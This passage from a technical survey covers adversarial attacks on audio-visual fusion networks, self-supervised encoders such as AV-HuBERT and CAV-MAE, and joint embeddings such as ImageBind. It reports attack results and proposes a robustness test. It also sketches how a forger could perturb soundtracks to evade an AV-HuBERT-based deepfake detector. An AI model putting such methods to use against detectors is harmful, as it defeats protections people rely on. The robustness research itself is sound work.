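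| Dataset | Both clean | Sound altered | Picture altered | Both altered | Picture-only network | Sound-only network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 88.46 | 20.19 | 16.35 | 0.00 | 81.73 | 59.62 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 72.42 | 11.18 | 9.63 | 0.32 | 66.08 | 35.99 |
| AVE | 70.40 | 15.17 | 10.20 | 0.25 | 65.17 | 29.85 |

Guessing would score about 9 per cent on MIT-MUSIC and just under 4 per cent on the other two. On Kinetics-Sounds, the picture-only network gets 66.08 per cent of the clips right, while the fusion network with altered sound gets 11.18 per cent. The altered sound therefore overrides the picture on at least 83 per cent of the clips that the picture-only network gets right. The clean picture still helps a little, since the sound-only network falls to 0.10 per cent under the same attack.

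These numbers are of limited use because a budget of 0.06 is large for a waveform, as the previous section explained. Tian and Xu's plots over a range of budgets show performance falling more slowly at first. At small budgets the fusion network still does better than a network given only the clean stream, but it drops below that level as the budget grows. The budget at which the two curves cross would be a more informative target for a pretrained model than the result at any single budget.

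The other problem is that Tian and Xu also report single-stream accuracies for the same datasets that are lower than those in the table above, such as 3.87 per cent for MIM on the sound of Kinetics-Sounds and the 13.46 per cent quoted earlier for PGD on the instrument solos. Accuracy with both streams altered by MIM is identical in the two sets of figures, so the single-stream attacks behind the lower figures probably had a larger budget. The table's figures are safer to cite because their budget is stated.

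Their image network is also a ResNet-18 that starts from pretrained weights. The baseline therefore has some pretraining on the image side, so a comparison with CAV-MAE or AV-HuBERT would test the value of pretraining on sound and picture together.

### Does the way of fusing matter?

Tian and Xu compared five ways of combining the sound vector $f_a$ with the picture vector $f_v$. The two simplest add or concatenate them. FiLM computes $\alpha(f_a)\cdot f_v + f_a$, where $\alpha$ is a learned layer, so the sound rescales each component of the picture vector. The two gated versions scale each vector by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the other vector, then add or concatenate the results. All figures below are percentage accuracy on MIT-MUSIC under the one-step attack.

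| Fusion | Both clean | Sound altered | Picture altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| Concatenate | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| FiLM | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| Gated add | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| Gated concatenate | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

Tian and Xu conclude that more interaction between the streams during fusion may weaken a network against attacks on both. FiLM is the clearest case when only the sound changes, plausibly because the altered sound distorts the visual evidence before it reaches the final layer, which can't happen with concatenation. But the test set has only 104 clips. Concatenation beats addition by 17 clips when the sound is altered, and the best and worst fusion methods differ by six when the picture is. A one-step attack is also weak. MIM lowers the concatenating network's accuracy from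 51.92 to 20.19 per cent, and we can't tell from these data whether the ranking would hold under a ten-step attack.

A further experiment shows altered sound changing how a network processes an untouched frame. Tian and Xu built a network that locates the source of a sound by giving each image region $i$ a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(f_a\cdot f_v^i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_a\cdot f_v^j)}$$

Because $f_a$ appears in every weight, noise in the soundtrack can move the network's attention off the cello and onto the wall behind it. The evidence for this is a set of example images, with no failure rate reported.

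### Two clean streams against one altered stream

When a network has only sound and picture and the two conflict, it has no majority to follow. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes defence easier by using three sources and altering only one. Its largest dataset with sound is EPIC-Kitchens, which has 39,596 clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The network labels each action with one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns, using video frames, motion between frames and a spectrogram of the sound.

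The concatenating network gets 30.2 per cent of the actions right on clean clips and 0.0 per cent after ten steps of PGD on the spectrogram alone. A network trained without sound gets 25.6 per cent, so the unaltered frames and motion were informative but did not offset the altered sound. Attacking only the frames or only the motion also reduced accuracy to 0.0 per cent. Averaging the outputs of three separate single-source networks gave 0.0 per cent in all three cases too.

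The second task with sound is CMU-MOSI, in which a network judges from a film reviewer's words, voice and face whether the opinion is positive or negative. Adding sound to words and video raises clean accuracy from 78.64 to 79.82 per cent. When an attacker alters the sound, accuracy drops to 56.92 per cent, where guessing would give 50. That is about 22 points below the accuracy without sound, so a developer can't conclude that a stream is harmless just because it adds little accuracy.

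To locate the weakness, Yang, Lin and colleagues then perturbed the feature vector that the audio extractor produces. Action accuracy was again 0.0 per cent, and a better audio extractor would not have helped, because the attack bypasses it. The experiment doesn't establish whether noise in the sound could change the features in this way, so it is unclear how realistic the attack is. They also optimised noise on a classifier that used only the audio extractor, with no access to the fusion layer or the other streams. This noise transferred to the fused network, leaving 0.4 per cent of actions correct. A later section discusses this kind of transfer.

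They also report that fusing the streams early lowers accuracy under attack. On CMU-MOSI, a transformer that fuses words, voice and face from the start got 15.9 per cent right when the sound was altered, compared with 56.92 per cent for the network that fuses late. On UCF-101, a set of action videos, they treated several frames of one video as separate inputs and altered a single frame. Top-1 accuracy was as follows.

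| Frames given to the network | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, one frame altered | 16.3% | 20.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Late fusion, one frame altered | 46.9% | 62.0% | 66.7% | 67.0% |

Both networks score around 70 per cent on clean frames. Additional clean frames help the late-fusion network a great deal but the early-fusion network very little. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that early mixing lets the altered input influence the features extracted from the clean frames. If that is right, the architecture of AV-HuBERT, which joins the streams before its transformer, would make it vulnerable, and that of CAV-MAE, which has a single joint layer, less so. Pretraining would have to more than offset this vulnerability.

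None of these figures is a baseline for a two-stream model, because the clean sources outnumber the altered one. The audio budget, which lets the attacker change each spectrogram value by up to 0.8, is also on a different scale from Tian and Xu's. If the spectrogram values are natural logarithms of energy, the attacker could change the energy in each cell by a factor of up to 2.2, or about 3.5 decibels.

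### Why one stream can be enough

Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to expect a second stream to protect a network. Their Theorem 1 states that, for at least one clip, an attacker can change the fused network's answer by adding no more noise to one stream than is needed to change the answer of a network using that stream alone.

A small linear classifier shows how this happens. It adds a score from the sound to a score from the picture and answers "siren" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Its input is a clip of a barking dog with a fire engine parked behind it.

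- The sound's vector is $f_a=(1,4)$ with weights $a=(1,-1)$, which gives $1-4=-3$, clearly "dog".
- The picture's vector is $f_v=(1,1)$ with weights $b=(2,-1)$, which gives $2-1=1$, weakly "siren" because of the fire engine.
- The total is $-2$, and the answer is "dog".

The attacker now adds noise that moves the sound's vector to $(2.25,\,2.75)$. The sound's score becomes $-0.5$ and the total becomes $0.5$, so the classifier answers "siren". The untouched picture made the attack easier, because a classifier that used only the sound, with the same weights, would still answer "dog" at $-0.5$.

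The proof generalises this. Let the sound's score be $-s$ and the picture's be $t$, with $s>t>0$. As the noise grows towards the level that would flip the sound-only answer, the sound's score rises continuously from $-s$ to 0 and passes $-t/2$ on the way. The total is then $t/2$, which is positive, so the fused answer has already changed. If instead $t$ is larger than $s$, the fused network is wrong on the clean clip and no attack is needed.

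The argument depends on the two streams disagreeing. Without the fire engine, the picture's score is $-1$ and the total is $-4$. The attacker must then raise the sound's score by more than 4, whereas 3 would have been enough against the sound alone, so the clean picture does protect the network. The theorem needs only one clip in which the streams disagree. It doesn't establish how often such clips occur, or what perturbation budget on the waveform would produce the required shift. The proof also gives the fused network the same weights as the two single-stream classifiers, but in practice training fits both sets of weights together.

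Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, get closer to a budget. For a network that concatenates its two vectors, they prove a lower limit on the size of any change to the sound that can flip the answer from the correct class $y$ to the nearest rival $j$:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{s_y - s_j}{c_a\,\tau_a},\qquad c_a=\|w^a_y-w^a_j\|_2$$

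The numerator is the correct class's lead in the fused score, and $c_a$ measures how strongly the final layer weights the sound in choosing between the two classes. $\tau_a$ is the fastest rate at which a change in the input can move the sound's vector towards the rival class. In the example, the lead is 2 and $c_a$ is $\sqrt2$. If $\tau_a$ were 10, no change with a Euclidean norm below 0.14 could succeed. Without the fire engine, this limit would double to 0.28.

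For an attack on the picture, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes $c_v\tau_v$. The stream with the larger product is therefore the weaker one. Training can make this worse, because a network that learns to rely on one stream gives it large weights, and may do so even if that stream's encoder is easy to disturb. The formula is better for explaining results than for predicting them, since $\tau_a$ is very hard to compute tightly for a deep network.

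### Which stream is the weak one?

The studies disagree about which stream is more vulnerable, even on the same data. On Kinetics-Sounds, Yang, Wei and colleagues found that attacks on the sound did more harm than attacks on the picture, both with ordinary training and with three training methods meant to add robustness. Tian and Xu found the picture slightly more vulnerable, and Li and colleagues found it far more vulnerable (see the previous section).

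The most likely explanation is the budget. *Push-Pull* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an extreme case. It attacks TalkNet, a network that uses attention between a cropped face video and a soundtrack to decide whether the visible person is speaking. On 450 samples that the network had classified correctly, mean average precision fell from 100 per cent to 99 with altered sound, 77 with altered video and 65.2 with both. The budget was 0.0005 for sound and 0.5 for video, and the two have no common scale. Chen and colleagues report that audio-only attacks barely affect such systems, but with budgets this different, the result doesn't show that the sound stream itself is harder to attack.

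On AudioSet, where the task is to name sounds, Li and colleagues' results are more even across the two streams. The fusion network's mean average precision was 0.339 with altered video, close to the 0.310 reported earlier for altered sound, and 0.182 with both altered. Their sound-only network fell from 0.383 to 0.183 under attack, so the fusion network's 0.044 lead on clean clips disappears when both streams are attacked. Sounds with simple waveforms, such as sirens, bells and crying children, held up better than traffic or machinery, so the same network can look more or less robust depending on the mix of classes in the test set.

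### Attacks on both streams, and on networks the attacker cannot inspect

A white-box attack on one network reveals little about what an attacker with only a similar network could do. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, researchers trained eight fusion networks on Kinetics-Sounds, with two choices each for the image encoder, the audio encoder and the fusion step (adding or concatenating). They first checked which stream mattered more by blanking out up to 30 per cent of the time span. Blanking the video lowered accuracy by 12.3 points more than blanking the sound did, so the network relied more on the picture.

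They then altered both streams of each clip with a single gradient step on one of the concatenating networks. The attack succeeded on 78.3 per cent of clips against that network and an average of 31.7 per cent against the other seven. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the paper equates success with the victim's misclassification rate, and Tian and Xu's network misclassifies 27.6 per cent of Kinetics-Sounds clips with no attack. If the 31.7 per cent includes clips that the seven networks already got wrong, the attack transferred very little, but if it covers only clips they first got right, the attack transferred on nearly a third of them.

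A stronger attack, which also drives the sound and picture vectors apart and targets features that persist over time, had a 95.2 per cent success rate across the eight networks, including the one it was made on. Noise optimised on seven networks at once fooled the eighth every time. Running the plain attack for more steps reduced transfer, presumably because the noise then fits the quirks of the surrogate, so the best white-box attack is not the best transfer attack. Chen and colleagues had little success transferring noise to TalkNet from two variants of it, one without attention between the streams and one with a different audio input.

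How far do results with both streams altered bear on an attacker who holds only one? An attacker with both can always leave the picture alone, so

$$\max_{\delta_a} L(x_a+\delta_a,\;x_v,\;y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v} L(x_a+\delta_a,\;x_v+\delta_v,\;y)$$

The loss under a joint attack is an upper bound on the loss under a sound-only attack, but it gives no lower bound. On Kinetics-Sounds, Li and colleagues found a wide gap, with accuracy of 5.0 per cent when both streams were altered and 85.6 per cent when only the sound was. The networks in the transfer study also relied on the picture, so much of the 78.3 per cent may come from the altered video. Neither that figure nor the 31.7 per cent can serve as a baseline for attacks on sound alone.

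### Figures for a pretrained model to beat

The most usable baseline for attacks on one stream is Tian and Xu's on Kinetics-Sounds, with 3,103 test clips in 27 classes. Their concatenating network scores 72.42 per cent on clean clips, 11.18 with altered sound and 9.63 with an altered picture. Accuracy from the clean stream alone is 66.08 per cent for the picture and 35.99 for the sound. The attacks are white-box, run ten steps of MIM and change each audio sample or pixel by at most 0.06. A pretrained model that keeps 40 per cent accuracy under a limit of 0.002 is not necessarily more robust than this network, because nobody has shown that the network would do worse at that limit.

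Li and colleagues' AudioSet result is the better reference for naming sounds at scale. Mean average precision fell from 0.427 to 0.310 when the sound was altered. The attack used 20 steps of PGD under a Euclidean limit of 0.1, which is small when spread over a whole clip, so a stronger attack may well push the score lower. Either way, the published number is best used as a check on the tester's own code. Tian and Xu's network consists of a ResNet-18 and eight convolutional layers for the sound, so retraining it and attacking it alongside the pretrained model takes little compute. Doing so removes differences in clip length, sampling rate and attack budget from the comparison.

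## Testing self-supervised audio-visual encoders

If a self-supervised encoder is more robust than the retrained fusion network when one stream is corrupted, the likely reason is that pretraining taught it to use the other stream. AV-HuBERT and CAV-MAE are pretrained in quite different ways, and only some of their pretraining steps could have that effect.

### What AV-HuBERT learns from

AV-HuBERT learns by predicting the clusters of hidden speech frames, and the main part of its loss is

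$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\in M}\log p_t(c_t)$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden frames, $c_t$ is the right cluster for frame $t$ and $p_t(c_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to it. A cluster roughly corresponds to a speech sound. Shi and colleagues alternate between clustering and prediction for five rounds.

When a frame's sound is missing but the lips are visible, the lips are the best evidence of what the speaker said. Modality dropout extends this to whole recordings, but only when a stream is plainly missing.

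Added noise comes closer to an attack. In the noise-trained version of AV-HuBERT, Shi and colleagues mix the same kinds of noise that they test with into a quarter of the training recordings, at the same energy as the speech (0 dB). They still take the cluster numbers from the clean recordings, so the network receives misleading sound along with the correct answer. When the noise is another voice, the lips show which speaker to follow, which sound alone often couldn't do. WavLM, an audio-only speech model, is also trained with second voices mixed in, but the overlap has to stay below half so that the main speaker is clear.

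Masking and modality dropout stop when fine-tuning begins. The model then has to retain whatever it learned from them while it trains on complete recordings, in which the sound alone is usually enough for the task.

### What CAV-MAE learns from

CAV-MAE's loss adds a reconstruction term to the contrastive one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_r+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_c,\qquad \lambda_c=0.01$$

$\mathcal{L}_r$ is the mean squared error on the hidden patches of the spectrogram and the frame. Gong and colleagues run the joint layer three times per clip, once on the sound's tokens, once on the picture's tokens, and once on both together. The first two runs give the vectors for the contrastive loss, and the third feeds the reconstruction. The sound and picture are run separately for the contrastive loss because matching their vectors would be trivial if the sound's vector could contain information from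 the picture.

A quarter of the spectrogram stays visible during reconstruction, and neighbouring patches are probably a better guide to a hidden one than the picture is, so reconstruction may not teach the network to infer a bark from the sight of a dog. Gong and colleagues found that a plain audio-visual masked autoencoder, without the contrastive loss, made little use of the pairing between sound and picture. Adding the contrastive loss forces the audio and visual vectors to share information. With three quarters of each input hidden, the network still picked the right partner from 27 candidates about 72 per cent of the time.

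This training leaves a gap that matters for attacks, because CAV-MAE's fusion never receives a soundtrack that contradicts the picture. The contrastive loss compares mismatched sounds and pictures, but only after the network has processed them separately. The forward pass that combines the streams always receives a sound and a picture from the same video. Noise-trained AV-HuBERT, by contrast, receives a contradictory soundtrack whenever a second speaker talks over the first.

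### Gains under ordinary noise

AV-HuBERT performs well in noise. The table gives Shi and colleagues' word error rates, in per cent, for the noise-trained model after fine-tuning on 433 hours of transcribed speech. On clean recordings, the rates are 1.6 with sound alone and 1.4 with sound and lip video.

| Noise | Input | −10 dB | −5 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babble | Sound only | 97.5 | 62.3 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
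| Babble | Sound and lips | 34.9 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Second speaker | Sound only | 81.7 | 56.2 | 37.3 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Second speaker | Sound and lips | 11.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Music and natural sounds | Sound only | 38.7 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Music and natural sounds | Sound and lips | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Much of the benefit of seeing the speaker's lips comes from pretraining, especially when labels are scarce. With 30 hours of transcribed speech, adding the video cut the average error rate in noise from 59.2 to 42.9 per cent for a network trained from scratch, removing about a quarter of its errors. For a network pretrained on clean recordings, it cut the rate from 39.8 to 9.3 per cent, removing about three quarters. With 433 hours, the video removed 62 per cent of the errors made by the network trained from scratch.

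It is less clear which part of pretraining does the work. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Hearing Lips in Noise*, list AV-HuBERT's error rates separately for clean and noisy pretraining and fine-tuning. These are the rates with a second speaker in the recording:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | −10 dB | −5 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 93.4 | 71.6 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
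| Clean | Noisy | 15.9 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Noisy | Clean | 18.8 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Noisy | Noisy | 11.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The first row is the most informative for a tester. Its model was trained with masking and modality dropout and had an undamaged view of the lips, but it still got 93.4 per cent of the words wrong when a louder voice spoke over the first. Fine-tuning on clean speech seems unlikely to have erased what the model had learnt about lips, because the model in the third row had the same fine-tuning after noisy pretraining and its error rate is 18.8 per cent. The simpler reading is that training with missing sound doesn't prepare a network for plausible sound with the wrong content.

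Hu and colleagues' system can be trained without noise. It learns a mapping from lip shapes to clusters of speech sounds and uses it to restore clean audio features from the video. With clean data in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the error rate at −10 dB fell from 93.4 to 20.4 per cent. The restored features depend only on the video, so noise in the soundtrack can't alter them.

### Predicting clean features from corrupted streams

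Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation*, extend the use of noisy inputs and clean targets to the video. They continue pretraining the noise-trained AV-HuBERT with two copies of the network. The student receives damaged recordings, and the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, receives the clean ones. The earlier encoder AV-data2vec uses the same scheme but only with masked frames.

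The new model, CAV2vec, has two extra tasks. In one, the student sees only the damaged video $\tilde V$ and has to match the teacher's features for the clean sound $A$. In the other, it receives only the damaged sound $\tilde A$ and has to match the features of the clean video $V$:

$$\sum_{t\in C^v}\ell\big(f_\theta(0;\tilde V)_t,\;f(A;0)_t\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t\in C^a}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A;0)_t,\;f(0;V)_t\big)$$

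Here $f_\theta$ is the student, $f$ the teacher, $\ell$ a distance, and $C^v$ and $C^a$ the damaged video and audio frames. Objects over the mouth, blur and pixel noise damage the video, and loud background sound (−10 dB) covers 30 to 50 per cent of the soundtrack.

All the models compared were fine-tuned on similarly damaged recordings. With objects over the mouth and noise in the sound, CAV2vec averaged a word error rate of 5.1 per cent, AV-HuBERT 6.0 and AV-data2vec 6.2. With hands over the mouth, which was not in any model's training data, the rates were 5.2, 6.2 and 6.5. On clean speech, all three had error rates of about 1.5 per cent. CAV2vec's gains are modest, but the extra training takes only about 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain AV-HuBERT.

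The same comparison bears on the suspicion that early fusion makes a network fragile. RAVEn and BRAVEn, which keep separate encoders for sound and lips, averaged 15.2 and 12.2 per cent, far worse than the early-fusion models. This doesn't rule out the suspicion, because the early-fusion models AV-HuBERT and AV-data2vec also had noise in their pretraining.

Results for CAV-MAE are less favourable in *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025), which damaged both streams at once with fifteen matched disturbances, such as rain on the lens together with the sound of rain. At the highest severity, CAV-MAE's accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds fell from 88.1 to 58.2 per cent. UAVM, a network with one transformer for both streams, fell from 78.1 to 48.1. Both lost about 30 points, so CAV-MAE's lead was about the same as on clean clips. Every model in the benchmark had some pretraining and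 both streams were damaged, so the results can't show how much pretraining helps when only one stream is damaged.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

The step from these results to adversarial robustness fails even in a very simple model. Suppose the network's lead for the right answer is a weighted sum of the $d$ audio samples, $w\cdot x_a$, plus a fixed contribution from the picture. Noise that changes each sample by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random shifts the lead by a typical amount of

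$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}=\varepsilon\,\omega\sqrt d$$

where the right-hand side assumes that all the weights have the same size $\omega$. Most of the random changes cancel. An attacker instead chooses the sign of each change to match the weight, as the fast gradient sign method does, so that every sample pushes the same way:

$$\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon\,\omega\,d$$

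The ratio between the two is $\sqrt d$. A ten-second clip has 160,000 samples, so the attack shifts the lead 400 times as far as random noise of the same energy. With $\varepsilon=0.002$ and $\omega=0.01$, random noise typically shifts the lead by 0.008 and the attack shifts it by 3.2. If the clean lead is 2, the attack will always change the answer and random noise practically never will. Random noise would have to be 52 dB louder to shift the lead by 3.2.

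Training on random noise needn't close this gap. For a linear model with a squared loss and independent noise $n$ of variance $\sigma^2$ on each sample, the average loss over the noise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+n)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2$$

Training therefore shrinks the sum of squared weights, whereas the attack's effect depends on the sum of their absolute values. For example, if a signal has the same strength in all $d = 160{,}000$ samples, one detector could read a single sample with weight 1, and another could average all the samples with weight $1/d$ each. Random noise disturbs the second detector 400 times less, but an attacker can shift the output of either by $\varepsilon$.

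The factor of 400 is a guide to the possible size of the gap, but it can't predict how AV-HuBERT would behave, because real networks aren't linear and their weights are uneven. If only 100 samples mattered, the attacker's advantage would be at most a factor of ten. Babble also differs from random noise because it resembles speech and may push the network in consistent directions.

Speech denoisers are real networks trained to remove noise, so they can show whether such training protects against adversarial noise. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran PGD against four open-source denoisers. They kept the perturbation 12 dB below the level at which, according to a model of hearing, the speech would mask it. The attack made all four denoisers output unintelligible speech, even when the input had almost no background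 noise, although exploding gradients partly shielded one of them. Listeners mostly couldn't tell the altered input from the original, and they confirmed that the output of three of the denoisers was unintelligible.

Each attack took about an hour of computing for a single recording, with 5,000 to 20,000 steps depending on the model. Noise made for one denoiser didn't work on another. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, which is a reason not to expect a pretrained encoder's size alone to provide much protection.

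### Published attacks on these encoders

CAV-MAE is the only self-supervised audio-visual encoder with a published gradient attack. *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs* (2025) altered the video, left the sound intact, and compared CAV-MAE with language models that take both audio and video. CAV-MAE's accuracy in per cent was as follows.

| Dataset | Clean | One-step attack on the video | PGD on the video |
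|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50 | 82.3 | 43.2 | 31.4 |
| VGGSound | 65.5 | 39.1 | 36.3 |

The attack success rates given for PGD, 61.8 and 44.6 per cent, equal the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. They are therefore performance drop rates, and the true success rates are at least this high.

The same evaluation also compared ordinary corruption with an optimised attack, PGD, on the VGGSound video given to CAV-MAE, keeping the sound the same. Accuracy was between 52.7 and 58.9 per cent under fifteen kinds of ordinary corruption and 36.3 per cent under PGD. Under ordinary corruption, the model could still classify over half the clips correctly from the sound and what remained of the picture. Its much lower accuracy under PGD suggests that the altered picture was overriding the sound. A run with the picture blanked out would test this directly.

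Attacks succeeded much less often against the language models than against CAV-MAE, the pretrained audio-visual encoder used as a baseline. The test included no network trained from scratch, so it can't show whether pretraining helped.

The researchers attacked only the video because the code that prepares the sound isn't differentiable. This engineering obstacle isn't evidence of how robust the audio side is. Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem with TalkNet and rewrote its feature extraction in PyTorch so that gradients could reach the waveform. The same rewrite would work for CAV-MAE's spectrogram.

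There seems to be no published gradient attack on AV-HuBERT or on MAViL, a relative of CAV-MAE that adds contrastive matching within each stream. The claim that these models are robust rests on tests with ordinary noise, as does Kim and colleagues' evidence on AV-data2vec and CAV2vec. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019), the nearest precedent, predates these models. It covers attacks on a recogniser trained only for that task, including a method that can make a recogniser transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choice. The method is not specific to the older network, so it should run on a fine-tuned AV-HuBERT with few changes.

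The lack of attacks on AV-HuBERT matters because other systems already build on it. The deepfake detector in *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) uses AV-HuBERT features for both audio and video. A forger trying to evade it could download AV-HuBERT and optimise faint noise on the forged soundtrack until the encoder's output resembled that of a genuine clip, without using the detector. Nobody appears to have tried this. Noise made on an audio-only speech model might also work against AV-HuBERT. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes attacks through self-supervised speech features that aim for this kind of transfer between speech recognisers.

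### The missing experiment

The cleanest test would train one classifier head on several versions of the same encoder. CAV-MAE on VGGSound suits it, since the dataset has about 200,000 training clips and over 14,000 test clips in 309 classes. The head can be a single linear layer on the average of the joint layer's output tokens. Four networks would share it:

| Network | Starting weights of the encoder | What the labelled clips train |
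|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Published CAV-MAE | The head only |
| Fine-tuned | Published CAV-MAE | Head and encoder |
| Image start | The image autoencoder that CAV-MAE itself starts from | Head and encoder |
| From scratch | Random | Head and encoder |

Without the image start, a lead over the network trained from scratch might come from knowledge of pictures alone.

The tester then attacks the audio waveform fed to each network, with budgets of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and leaves the picture unchanged. PGD starts at 100 steps, and the tester doubles the number until the damage stops growing. Three losses are worth combining clip by clip: the classification loss, the distance between the encoder's output and its clean value, and the similarity between the sound's vector and the picture's. Lowering that similarity undoes the alignment that CAV-MAE's contrastive training built, and the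 strongest attack in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* also lowers it. The tester then repeats the procedure on the video with the sound intact. The noise has to cover all ten frames because CAV-MAE averages its predictions over them. A random sample of 2,000 test clips gives a margin of error of about two points.

The comparison depends on how often the altered stream overrides the clean one on clips that the network gets right from the clean stream alone. If the frozen and fine-tuned encoders both have lower rates than the other two networks, audio-visual pretraining helps. If only the frozen encoder does, training on labels removed the benefit. If the pretrained encoders do better under random noise but not under optimised noise, averaging can explain their robustness. The tester should also run the noise made on the frozen encoder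 against the fine-tuned one, which takes almost no extra work and shows how much of a product's weakness comes from public weights.

Testing an encoder's robustness on one task may not be enough. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) attacked image encoders by targeting their output vectors and the outputs of the tasks built on them. Adversarial fine-tuning methods that earlier work had tested only on classification made the encoders considerably worse at other tasks, on both clean and attacked images. For CAV-MAE, matching sounds to pictures would be a good second task.

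Testing AV-HuBERT requires a variant of the experiment that replaces the classifier head with a speech decoder and uses the likelihood of the correct transcript as the attacker's loss. The tester should train on all 433 hours of transcribed speech, because the clean word error rates are then fairly similar, at 3.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch and 1.4 per cent for the pretrained one. With 30 hours the rates are 20.8 and 3.3 per cent, and that gap would obscure any difference in robustness. The test should include both the clean-pretrained and the noise-trained versions, because their performance differs widely when a second speaker talks. It could also include CAV2vec, whose extra training takes only eight to ten hours on four GPUs.

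## Testing joint embedding models

An attack on the sound in a joint embedding model leaves the picture's vector unchanged, but it can move the sound's vector close to the vector of any picture or caption the attacker chooses.

### Why a shared space gives the attacker a target

The contrastive loss depends only on differences between similarities, so a sound's vector need not be close to its partner's in absolute terms. With $\tau=0.01$, a lead of 0.20 in similarity makes the right partner $e^{20}$ (nearly 500 million) times as likely as a given wrong one, so pulling the pair closer would barely reduce the loss.

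Even correct pairs have low similarity in ImageBind. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between a photo and its correct label, and 0.09 between a photo and a random label. For sounds, the figures were 0.11 and 0.01. An adversarially optimised sound can be much closer to a caption than a real recording of what the caption describes.

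The attacker picks a target caption $y_t$ and maximises the similarity to its vector:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{f_a(x_a+\delta)\cdot f_t(y_t)}{\|f_a(x_a+\delta)\|\,\|f_t(y_t)\|}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $f_a$ is the audio encoder and $f_t$ the text encoder. If the target is a picture, the image encoder replaces $f_t$. Zhang, Jha and colleagues solve this with PGD and call the result an adversarial illusion.

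An attack that only pushes the vector away from its clean value, like the one Hussain and colleagues use on omni-modal models, doesn't control where the vector ends up. Suppose the caption "a dog barks" lies at $(1,0,0)$, the caption "a siren" lies at $(0,1,0)$, and the third dimension represents properties that neither caption describes. The clean bark lies at $(0.8,0,0.6)$. An untargeted attack might move it to $(0.6,0,-0.8)$, at right angles to its starting point. Its similarity to "a dog barks" is still 0.6, compared with 0 for "a siren", so the answer doesn't change. A targeted attack that moves the vector a shorter distance, to $(0,0.8,0.6)$, changes the answer to "siren".

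### How well adversarial illusions work

Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which extends the image and text model CLIP to sound. They took 100 random inputs per dataset, gave each a random target, and ran 7,500 steps of PGD. The table gives the percentage of altered sounds that the models matched to the attacker's target. In classification, the model picks the label whose vector is closest to the sound's, and in retrieval it picks the closest caption.

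| Audio budget | ImageBind, classification | AudioCLIP, classification | ImageBind, retrieval | AudioCLIP, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 13 | 93 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 98 | 48 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The AudioCLIP and ImageBind columns aren't comparable because AudioCLIP's budget applies to a waveform and ImageBind's to a spectrogram, so AudioCLIP's much weaker results at small budgets don't show that it is less robust. On a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, noise at 0.005 is 20 dB below a recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, and noise at 0.05 is as loud as the recording. Repeating the ImageBind attack on the waveform would allow a comparison and ensure that the altered sounds can be played.

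Images needed even less change. Attacks that altered them by at most one brightness level out of 255 succeeded 93 per cent of the time on ImageBind and 90 per cent on AudioCLIP, and a limit of four levels gave 100 per cent on both. An ordinary image classifier still gave the original label to 77 per cent of the images altered by up to 16 levels, compared with 85 per cent of the clean ones.

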